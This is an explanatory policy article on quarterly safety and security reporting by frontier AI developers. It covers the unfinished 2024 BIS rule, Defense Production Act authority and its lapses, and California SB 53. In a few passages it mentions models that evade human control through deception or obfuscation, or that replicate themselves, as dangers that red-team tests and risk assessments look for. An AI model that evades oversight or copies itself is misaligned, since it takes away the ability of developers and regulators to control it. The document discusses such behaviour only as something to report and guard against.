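# Quarterly Reporting of Safety and Security Practices to a Government Regulator for Dual-Use AI Models

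## Background: the 2024 proposal and what became of it

Under quarterly reporting of safety and security practices, the companies that train the largest AI models tell a government agency every three months what they are building, how they test it and how they protect it. The main American attempt at this was a September 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls and surveys the industries that national defence depends on. BIS never put the proposal into force.

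A regulator that wants quarterly reports has to decide what they should cover besides the developer's activity that quarter. A company that trains nothing new between January and March may still hold a powerful model from two years earlier. If the report covered only the quarter's activity, it would be empty, and the regulator would not learn how well the company guards the servers that hold the model or whether its engineers have maintained the protections against misuse. How much that matters depends on what the model can do.

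### Which models count

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 contained a definition of a dual-use foundation model, and BIS carried it over into the draft rule that it published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal of rules and notices. A model has to meet five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data (a model trained only on chest X-rays would fall outside).
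- Its training generally uses self-supervision, which means that the model learns by predicting missing pieces of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, and nobody has to label each example by hand.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

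The condition about dangerous tasks matters most, since many harmless general-purpose models could meet the other four. The definition gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many kinds of target. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The first two are worrying mainly because a person could use the model to do harm, while a model that evades control is dangerous because of its own behaviour, even if no user intends harm. The definition introduces the examples with "such as", so a model with another capability of comparable seriousness would also count.

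A model still counts if its developer releases it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. A developer would therefore describe its safeguards in a report, but could not cite them as a reason not to file one. BIS gave no reason for this clause in the notice. A likely reason is that safeguards only try to block access to a capability that remains in the model. Users find ways around them, and someone with a full copy of the model can often remove them. If safeguards exempted a model, the regulator would not receive reports on the models whose safeguards it most needs to follow.

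The definition is hard to apply because it sets no numerical thresholds for "high levels of performance", "serious risk" or "easily modified", and a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until after training and testing. BIS therefore tied the duty to notify to the amount of computing power in a training run or a computing cluster, which a company can work out in advance.

### Weights, red teams and two kinds of measure

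Model weights are the numerical parameters in the layers of a neural network. They are stored as a set of very large files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. That person can run it on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and train it further for purposes the developer would have refused. BIS therefore planned to ask about both the ownership and the possession of weights. A company may own a model whose weights are stored in another company's data centre, and the regulator would then need to know about the protections at both companies.

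Red-team testing is structured adversarial testing. People who take the part of an attacker, or of a determined misuser, try to draw out harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and other flaws, often in a controlled setting and in collaboration with the developer. BIS listed the kinds of result it had in mind:

- whether a model lowers the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
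- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it can replicate or propagate itself.

This list does not match the three example dangers in the definition. It omits chemical and nuclear weapons and deception, and it adds self-replication. The mismatch probably would not have mattered much, because BIS could also have asked about other risks to national security.

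A safety measure limits the harm from what a model does or helps a user do. One example is training a model to refuse to help make a pathogen more transmissible. A security measure protects the model, its weights or its training process from theft, tampering or unauthorised access, for instance by giving only a few named staff access to the servers that hold the weights. BIS mostly separated the two in its planned questions, grouping physical and cybersecurity protections with the training process and the weights, and measures "to meet safety objectives" with red-team results. However, it gave stronger "overall model security" as an example of safety work, along with better red-team performance.

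The distinction between safety and security matters because a safety measure usually depends on a security measure to stay in force. Refusal training works while the developer controls the model, but a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. A developer with excellent refusal training and poor server security therefore carries more risk than someone reading only the red-team section of its report would realize.

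### From the executive order to the proposed rule

In section 4.2 of the 2023 order, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reporting from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. He based the requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President require information from industry for national defence. Under a companion provision, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

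Commerce started with a survey, which BIS sent on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described this sharing of information, including safety tests, as chief among the order's 90-day goals. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Boak also reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests, but that the tests had no common standard yet and the National Institute of Standards and Technology still had to write one. Two developers could therefore both report a good result on biological risk after running tests of very different difficulty.

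Answering the survey was compulsory, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in its press release of 9 September 2024, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. That name makes sense if BIS saw the survey as a trial run for regular reporting, as the rest of the release suggests. Alan Estevez, then the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, presented the new reports as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of defence industries. BIS treats survey answers as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge how well the pilot went.

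The draft rule appeared in the Federal Register two days after the press release, on 11 September. A company with a large enough training run or computing cluster, under way or planned for the next six months, would notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would then send it questions. These had to cover four subjects, most of them in the wording of the 2023 order:

1. ongoing or planned activities to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
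2. the ownership and possession of model weights, with the measures that protect them;
3. the results of red-team testing, with the measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives;
4. other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national-security concerns.

BIS wrote in its press release that the proposed rule "requires" detailed reporting from developers, which can mislead readers about the rule's status. A proposed rule requires nothing until the agency issues a final one, so the 2024 text lists only duties that companies would have had.

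In the notice, BIS justified the reports mainly by the needs of the defence industry, whereas Buchanan had given a different main reason in January. BIS said military suppliers would want to build dual-use foundation models into their products, so the government had to know which companies were developing such models, how reliably the models worked and how well they would withstand cyberattack. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. A quarterly timetable makes sense for these purposes because BIS needs to keep its picture of the whole industry current. It is less suited to checking that a model is safe before public release, since a developer could finish testing a model and release it between two filing dates.

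Even so, the draft did not clearly guarantee such a picture. BIS said the reports would cover activities that occurred during the quarter or that a company planned for the following six months. It asked for public comments by 11 October 2024, including on whether reports should be quarterly, how it should collect and store the sensitive data, and where to set the thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) is a reply dated the last day of that period. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the quarterly information a "snapshot" of limited use without context. It asked that each company's first report summarise all applicable activities (the training runs and cluster acquisitions that trigger the duty to notify) and all safety and security measures in place up to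 the notification date. Each later quarter, the company would give an overview of changes to those measures for past, ongoing and planned activities. If the company discovered unforeseen behaviour between reports, meaning dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the activities already planned, it would have one week to tell BIS. It would mention the discovery again in its next quarterly report. The first filing can be called a baseline report, the later ones change reports and the one-week notification an urgent notice.

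The word "snapshot" is slightly unfair to BIS, which intended companies that had completed the January survey to report only additions, updates and changes since then. For those companies, the survey would have served as a rough baseline. The bureau's questions about weights and red-team results would also have covered measures that predated the quarter. But a company new to the system would have had no earlier survey, and under the draft text BIS would send its questions only after a company had notified it of an applicable activity. A company that trained nothing new between January and March, and had no plans to, would only have affirmed that it had no such activity, whatever it already held on its servers. The institute's version would have required a full account in every company's first report.

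### Revoked order, unfinished rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of 2023 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He confirmed the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter of 17 March, which Congress printed with that order's text as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He seems to have sent the letter for a technical reason, which was that the 2023 order had amended an older order on malicious cyber activity that rested on a declared national emergency. Trump wrote that this emergency remained in effect.

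The fate of the proposed rule is harder to establish because the revoking order does not mention it. Trump did tell the directors of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. That instruction covers the BIS proposal, so the review could have led to a formal withdrawal or to no action at all.

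Official records suggest that BIS never finalised the rule. The federal *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025 lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed under a deregulation order of that year. The Commerce Department's part of the list does not include the proposal's identifying number, 0694-AJ55, and its only entry with the BIS prefix concerns firearms licences. BIS had classed its AI proposal as a significant regulatory action, and the report counts only five of those across the government, so a final version would have been hard to overlook. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, also records that the document "has not been enacted or otherwise finalized". However, the entry's summary is based on a copy of the draft from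 15 November 2024, two months before the revocation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

None of this rules out a withdrawal. The fiscal-year list stops at the end of September 2025, and an agency might not have counted dropping a draft that had never taken effect as a completed action. The Unified Agenda, the federal government's regular list of rules in preparation, is a better place to look. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that the agenda's "completed" category includes rules that agencies have withdrawn since the previous edition. No such entry for the reporting rule has come to light, nor has a withdrawal notice. The record therefore supports describing the rule as "never finalised", but not as "withdrawn".

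Two actions on AI export rules are easy to mistake for a withdrawal of this rule, which concerns what American developers tell their own government about safety and security. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Commerce was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January. In March 2026 Commerce pulled a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

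Whether the proposed rule was withdrawn or abandoned makes little practical difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its legal authority and took most of the rule's questions from the order, so it could hardly issue the 2024 text unchanged. Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, and a future administration that wanted the reports could try again with a new draft.

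As of late 2026, no federal rule in force appears to require quarterly reports of this kind, though California has its own filing under state law. A developer that sent BIS a report modeled on the 2024 proposal today would be doing so voluntarily.

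## Finding the legal power to require reports

To require these reports, the government needs a law that covers the right companies and lets an official demand this information for this purpose. Two existing laws nearly do this. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the federal government demand almost any information from almost anyone, but only to support national defence and only while Congress keeps renewing the act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to file with the state about every three months, but only on one narrow subject. Congress could also pass a new law for this purpose, which would settle most of the legal doubts.

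### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Section 705 of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4555(a), lets the President obtain information, require people to report and keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may use these powers on "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so a company that has never sold anything to the military would still have to answer. BIS quoted the section in its Federal Register notice as the basis for the 2024 proposed rule.

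BIS planned to use only a small part of this power. The draft rule relied on emailed notices and written answers, with no inspections or testimony under oath. A later rule could go further without a change to the statute.

The words "or otherwise" are probably why BIS could send its compulsory survey in January 2024 without first publishing a rule. A future administration could send a similar survey every three months and get much of what the proposed rule would have produced. It might not need a new executive order on AI, because Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. Revoking the 2023 order on AI did not undo that delegation, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treats the 2012 order as current. But under a system of surveys, companies would have no published rule to plan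 around, and the next administration could end the system by no longer sending them.

A survey does need one clearance, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a request for information that does not display a valid OMB control number. BIS planned to use the number it already held for its surveys of defence industries. It estimated that the AI reports would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and it saw no need to change its estimates for the whole survey programme. BIS therefore treated the AI reports as another industrial survey, which is convenient for the agency, but it is debatable whether they are one.

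The draft rule set no penalty of its own for refusing to answer. BIS's compulsory surveys of other industries have usually carried a warning that failure to respond can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train one of these models, but prosecution is a more serious risk, as is a public dispute with a government that may also be a customer.

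### Surveying an industry or overseeing it

Section 705 covers almost anyone, but the President may use it only as he finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the DPA. This includes gathering information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defence. The industrial base is, roughly, the companies that make what national defence needs. Anyone who wants quarterly safety reports under this power therefore has to explain how those reports relate to supplying national defence.

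A sceptic would say that collecting these reports helps to administer a system of AI safety regulation that Congress never enacted, not the Defense Production Act (DPA). The rest of the DPA is mostly about getting goods made. Under Title I, the Congressional Research Service explains, the President can make companies put government orders first. Under Title III, he can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The original act also let him requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and real estate loans, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Neither Title I nor Title III gives him an evident power to license an AI model, set a safety standard for it or delay its release. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned from a report that a developer's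 safeguards were failing, it could not use the DPA to order a repair.

The form of the reports raises a similar doubt. BIS's ordinary surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, sometimes with a few questions specific to the industry. BIS conducts them to assess a sector at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the armed services and NASA. The proposed AI reports would have continued every quarter for as long as a company kept working at this scale, and BIS would have asked what happened when testers tried to get a model's help with a biological weapon. A judge who would accept a single survey of this kind might still object to a permanent requirement.

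BIS did not set out this objection in the notice, but its case about military suppliers works as an answer. It tied each kind of information to a decision that the government might have to make:

- whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model (from the number and character of the models under way);
- how far defence suppliers could use a model where an accident might injure or kill someone (from reliability tests);
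- which models were secure enough to build into essential products (from cybersecurity measures);
- whether to invest in countermeasures, and whether the safeguards against theft and misuse were good enough (from the dangerous capabilities that developers had found).

This argument works well for security. Aircraft, satellite and cybersecurity companies already use AI in their products, and BIS gave examples of each. If a company that makes missile launchers builds a commercial model into its targeting software, the Defense Department has an interest in knowing whether a hostile state could have tampered with the model during training. The argument also works for reliability, for much the same reason.

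The legal case is weaker for questions about misuse by the public. Whether a chatbot would help an amateur grow a pathogen has little bearing on whether a tank manufacturer can use the same model to improve a gearbox. BIS had to argue that the defence industry must prepare for whatever enemies might do with a model, and it is hard to see a limit to that argument, since enemies can misuse almost any technology. Still, the DPA defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security. The statute also lists industry studies as something the information power "includes", so they are an example of its use and not a limit on it. The President also has discretion over what is necessary.

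The DPA probably gives the government authority to require regular reports on security and reliability, but its authority to require reports on misuse is less certain. BIS never finalised the rule, so no court had a final version to review.

The same reasoning affects what the reports should contain. An assessment of what an industry can do has to cover what companies already have, not only what they have done since January. The baseline report that the Future of Life Institute asked for would therefore be easier to defend as an industry study than a snapshot report would be. Change reports look more like supervision than a study, but BIS could argue that an assessment of an industry moving this fast is out of date within months unless companies keep correcting it. BIS made a version of this argument in the notice, which refers to an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry".

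### A power that keeps expiring

Under the DPA's sunset clause, most of its powers end on a set date unless Congress renews them. A few sections are exempt, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the information power among them.

The power to require reports lapsed when the Defense Production Act reached its expiry date on 30 September 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts the gap, from October through November, as one of at least two in the past 40 years. In November Congress extended the expiry date to 30 January 2026. In December it used the annual defence authorisation act to extend the date again, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

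The latest extension keeps the DPA's information power in force until 11 December 2026. It is one sentence in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026, and it replaces the previous date of 30 September. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the bill in full. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions surface transportation and veterans' programmes among the authorities that the law extends, but not the DPA.

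Short extensions of the statute work badly for quarterly reporting. Under the 2024 proposed rule, companies would have sent notices on the 15th of January, April, July and October. If BIS had finalised the rule, the notice due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the statute's lapse, and a company could have argued that BIS had no power to demand it. The notice due on 15 January 2027 would fall after the current expiry date. A developer that disliked the reports could challenge them each time the statute lapsed, and a regulator would have trouble planning for a second year of filings.

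The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, which suggests that few people in either party want the statute to lapse. But the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expected Congress to have a crowded agenda as the 11 December deadline approached, and thought it might pass a large package, another stopgap into early 2027, or some of each. The DPA powers could therefore get another extension of only a few months.

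### What Congress could add

H.R. 7688 would keep the information power in force for longer, but it would not settle the dispute over what the power is for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill's new reporting duties would fall on federal agencies rather than AI developers, and would require the agencies to explain their strategies for using the DPA. The bill might help BIS a little by expanding the definition of national defence to emphasise public health events, which an official could cite when asking about biological misuse. However, it would also limit Title I orders to declared emergencies and disasters, so it would be hard to argue that the bill as a whole encourages freer use of the statute.

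A law that required the reports directly would do much more than the DPA. Congress could make public safety an explicit purpose, so BIS would no longer have to justify every question by the needs of military suppliers. The law could make the duty to report permanent and set a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. It could also give an agency the power to act on a bad report, which the DPA does not appear to provide.

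Such a law would have to explicitly require periodic reports. If developers only had to report incidents, the regulator would receive no report in a quarter when nothing went wrong, even if a company had removed half its protections. An audit would give the regulator an outsider's view of those protections, but only at the time of the audit. A bill can require incident reports, audits, or both and still leave the government without a continuous record of what protections each developer has in place.

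Congress could add a reporting requirement to the annual defence authorisation bill, which has become law for 65 years in a row. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026. The Senate's version had reached only the committee stage by late October, after a procedural vote to begin debate failed. Holland & Knight listed AI and cybersecurity among the likely points of negotiation, but only as a heading, which is not evidence that either version contains a duty to report.

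Congress might prefer to copy California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, opposes this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group accepts that SB 53 brings transparency and makes developers answerable for their own commitments, but considers transparency alone insufficient. Whether or not the group is right, SB 53 would be a poor model for anyone who wants cumulative quarterly reports.

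### California's three-month summary

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The duty to file is a single sentence, section 22757.12(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer must file "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the frontier models it develops. The summary goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Almost every phrase in the sentence narrows the duty:

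- "Large frontier developer" means a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.
- "A summary" means that the state does not get the assessment itself. The act sets no minimum contents, so a developer could try to comply with two paragraphs.
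- "Any assessment" covers the assessments that a company has made. The sentence does not order the company to make one.
- "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a short list: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
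- "Internal use" leaves out the risks from releasing a model to the public. It also seems to leave out theft, since a thief who runs a stolen copy is not using it inside the company.
- "Another reasonable schedule" is one that the developer specifies. It has to tell the office in writing but does not have to get its agreement, and the act does not define "reasonable".

The sentence ends with "with written updates, as appropriate", which could mean either that a developer must update the office when it changes its schedule or that it must update the summaries themselves. The second reading would come close to requiring change reports, but "as appropriate" would still leave the developer considerable discretion over when one was due.

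Other parts of the act make it hard for a company to avoid assessments altogether, even though the words "any assessment" do not themselves require one. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it assesses the risk from internal use. But the act does not say how often the developer must make these assessments. If a company committed in its framework to one internal-use assessment a year, three of its four quarterly summaries might contain nothing new.

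Suppose a developer makes its yearly assessment every December. In February it starts using a new model to write code for its own systems. In March it moves the weights of an older model to a data centre with fewer guards. On a literal reading, the developer could reach its April filing date with no new assessment to summarise, and the sentence would not require it to mention the data centre. BIS could have asked about the data centre under the 2024 draft rule, because its questions had to cover the measures that protect model weights.

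The developer may not have to file anything in April. Under the BIS draft, a company with nothing new would have had to affirm that fact, and failing to do so would have been a breach. SB 53 has no such rule, so an official at the Office of Emergency Services who hears nothing for six months may be unable to tell whether the developer has made no assessments, has chosen a slower schedule or has forgotten to file. But the schedule has to be in writing, so the official can check that first.

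California does collect information about security through the framework each company must publish, which has to describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the framework describes policy, and a company can carry out the same policy better or worse from one quarter to the next. The company may also redact the published text to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity or national security. These grounds are reasonable, but the redactions can remove the details a regulator would most want to read. A confidential quarterly filing would be the natural place for those details, but SB 53 does not require them there.

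The filing is so narrow partly because the bill changed in the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the state. The legislature seems to have designed the summary as a compromise over publicity rather than as a general account of a company's precautions. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is still a hundred times the fine BIS warns of in its surveys, though SB 53 carries no prison term and only the state's attorney general can sue.

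Some descriptions of SB 53 make the reporting duty sound firmer than it is. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that a company must periodically send the state an assessment of any catastrophic risks created by its internal use of its models. That is a fair account of the law's purpose, but the text requires only a summary of any assessment that exists, so the duty doesn't cover risks that haven't been assessed.

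The quarterly summary is still important because it covers the internal use of models, which public documents can miss. A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it, and SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it. Until then, the summary may be the only document about the model that any government receives.

### What is known about the filings

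Very little is known about how developers have used the system. The California Office of Emergency Services' web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for incident reports and the periodic summaries but gives no count of either. No count of the summaries has been found elsewhere, nor has a list of the schedules that developers have chosen.

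SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information, but the act only requires the report to cover critical safety incidents. The public may therefore never learn whether the office receives excellent summaries or none. The office could presumably publish a yearly count of filings and of the schedules in use without a new law, and this would reveal no trade secrets.

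*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, among them Ziosi (2026), examines how California should put the law into practice. They describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. They expect the early choices to last, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

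One of the paper's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

Their formula is demanding when applied to the three-month summaries. An official would need at least the underlying assessment to verify a summary, and the sentence that creates the duty does not require developers to provide it. Ziosi and the other authors also want California to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and so speed up its own development. That work would happen mostly inside companies, on models that the public might not yet have. The internal-use summary is the obvious way for California to get early warning of it, but the office would first have to decide what a summary should contain and how often a developer should make a new assessment.

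### Whether state filings can reach federal officials

National defence is a federal responsibility, so state filings are of limited use for it unless the state can share them with the federal government. SB 53 lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services share two kinds of report: those on critical safety incidents and those from employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security.

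The quarterly summaries are not on that list. The act does not expressly forbid the office to share them, but it tells the office to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know". A defence official with a good reason arguably qualifies. The more natural reading is that the legislature named the documents it was willing to send to Washington and left the summaries out, so a cautious state lawyer would probably refuse to share them.

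Even if the office shared the summaries, they would have gaps about defence. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer need not assess the dangers of the armed forces' lawful use of its model. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence contract with strict secrecy terms might therefore keep some information from the state altogether.

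New York will not fill these gaps soon. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is one of the state laws that Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors trace to SB 53's example. WXXI News and Mondaq reported during 2026 that developers must register with the state from November 2026. Registration is useful because a regulator cannot easily tell from outside who is training a very large model. But a register only identifies the developers, so a federal official would still need to find out how they protect their models.

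If Congress created a federal reporting duty, developers would want to satisfy both governments with one filing. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent, and a developer can then comply with that law instead. This provision does not cover the quarterly summary, which developers would still have to file with California, except to the extent that the federal law preempted SB 53.

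Until then, federal officials who want to see what California receives can ask the developer for it directly. SB 53 does not stop a company from giving BIS a copy of its own summary. If the company declined, BIS could try to compel it to hand over the summary under section 705 of the DPA, which covers the records of any person. BIS would have to tie the demand to national defence, and the power would have to be in force, since Congress has let it lapse before.

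## Deciding who files, on what trigger and how often

A power to demand reports leaves open which companies must file, what event triggers the duty and how often reports are due. BIS's 2024 proposed rule answered all three questions, and anyone drafting a new rule would probably start from it. Its main flaw is that it tied the filing duty to new activity. A company that finished a dangerous model and then trained nothing else at that scale could have stopped filing after about two years, even if it still held the model.

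### The procedure step by step

BIS would have applied the rule to "covered U.S. persons". Its definition in the Federal Register includes US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and every organisation formed under American law, with its foreign branches, so universities and nonprofits would have counted. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) that BIS did not mention subsidiaries. An American company might therefore have argued that the rule did not cover a training run by its Irish subsidiary on Irish servers.

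A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it was engaging in an applicable activity, or planned to within six months. There were two such activities:

- conducting a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with links of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

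An operation is a single step of arithmetic, so multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two. Reaching 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The same chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and BIS did not specify which precision to use. Two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), asked for one consistent way of counting. Both pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers.

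BIS's cluster trigger differs from the one in the 2023 executive order, which the Future of Life Institute quoted in its reply. The order covered machines in a single data centre connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-site condition and raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also left out models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. BIS planned a separate survey for those models.

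Each quarter would then have gone as follows:

1. The company emails BIS a notification by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. It lists applicable activities planned for the next six months, so a notification on 15 April looks ahead to 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions. The draft gives BIS no deadline for this.
3. The company answers within 30 calendar days.
4. If BIS finds a notification or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time BIS finds it still incomplete.
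5. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for an extension.

A company would have found it hardest to decide when an idea had become a plan. Winston & Strawn warned that BIS had taken its definition of "knowledge" from its export-control rules, where the word includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company might therefore have had to report a training run that its executives thought likely but had not approved. However, BIS did not use the word in the reporting duty itself, so the definition may have had no effect.

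### A year at one company

Larkfield is an invented American developer that has never filed before. The table shows a year for the company under the 2024 text, as if BIS had put the rule into force. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are also invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Larkfield notifies BIS that it will start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June. |
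| 25 April | BIS sends its questions. |
| 25 May | Larkfield's answers are due. |
| 5 June | BIS writes that the answer on protecting model weights is incomplete. |
| 19 June | The revised answer is due. |
| 24 June | BIS asks which contractors can reach the servers. |
| 1 July | The clarification is due. |
| 15 July | Larkfield notifies BIS of the run, now under way, and of another planned for November. BIS sends new questions. |
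| 15 October | The first run ended in September. Larkfield notifies BIS of it and of the November plan, and another round of questions follows. |
| November | Larkfield cancels the second run and uses its chips to serve customers. |
| 15 January | Larkfield affirms that it has no applicable activities. |

The first round of questions ends only two weeks before the next notification is due. If BIS had taken a month to send its questions instead of ten days, Larkfield would still have been correcting its April answers when the July notification was due.

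Larkfield does not have to explain the cancelled run. An official could work out that it never happened by comparing the October and January emails, but would have to remember to do so.

### How much training fits between two filings

A cluster at the threshold can perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40% of full speed is a more realistic assumption. At that rate, the run takes about 29 days. A quarter has about 91 days, so the cluster could complete three such runs, one after another, between two filing dates.

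The Future of Life Institute made the full-speed calculation in a footnote and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, since a cluster of that size would need roughly a quarter for a run of 10^26 operations. That figure is right to the nearest power of ten. The run would take 116 days at full speed and more than nine months at 40% use. For it to take one quarter at 40% use, the threshold would have to be about 3 × 10^19.

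The look-ahead is supposed to deal with fast runs by having companies report them to BIS before they begin, but it covers only runs planned by the time the company files. Suppose Larkfield decided on 20 April, five days after filing, to start a new run the same day. It could finish by 19 May and release the model in June, before the July notification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, warned BIS that developers might have an incentive to start risky runs just after a report. It wanted developers to tell BIS about such unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week.

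The company might have left the run out of even its July notification. BIS mentioned the past quarter's activities only in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the rule's text. The sentence on what a notification must identify covers only activities planned for the next six months, and the run would be over by 15 July. A careful company would report it anyway, and BIS could have asked about it, but the final rule should have required companies to list every applicable activity since their last notification.

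Computing power has also become far more plentiful since 2024. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, at the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is enough for about 20 clusters at the 2024 threshold.

### When a company holds a model but trains nothing

After its January affirmation, Larkfield still holds the weights of the model it finished in September. Suppose it lays off half its security staff in February. On 15 April it can truthfully affirm that it has no applicable activities, because it has trained nothing above 10^26 operations and acquired no cluster. The affirmation would not include the layoffs. Larkfield would send seven affirmations, the last 18 months after the first, and then nothing until it had an applicable activity again.

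Winston & Strawn told clients that, under the draft, a single report would commit them to seven affirmations. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that a company would then be exempt from further affirmations unless it resumed applicable activities.

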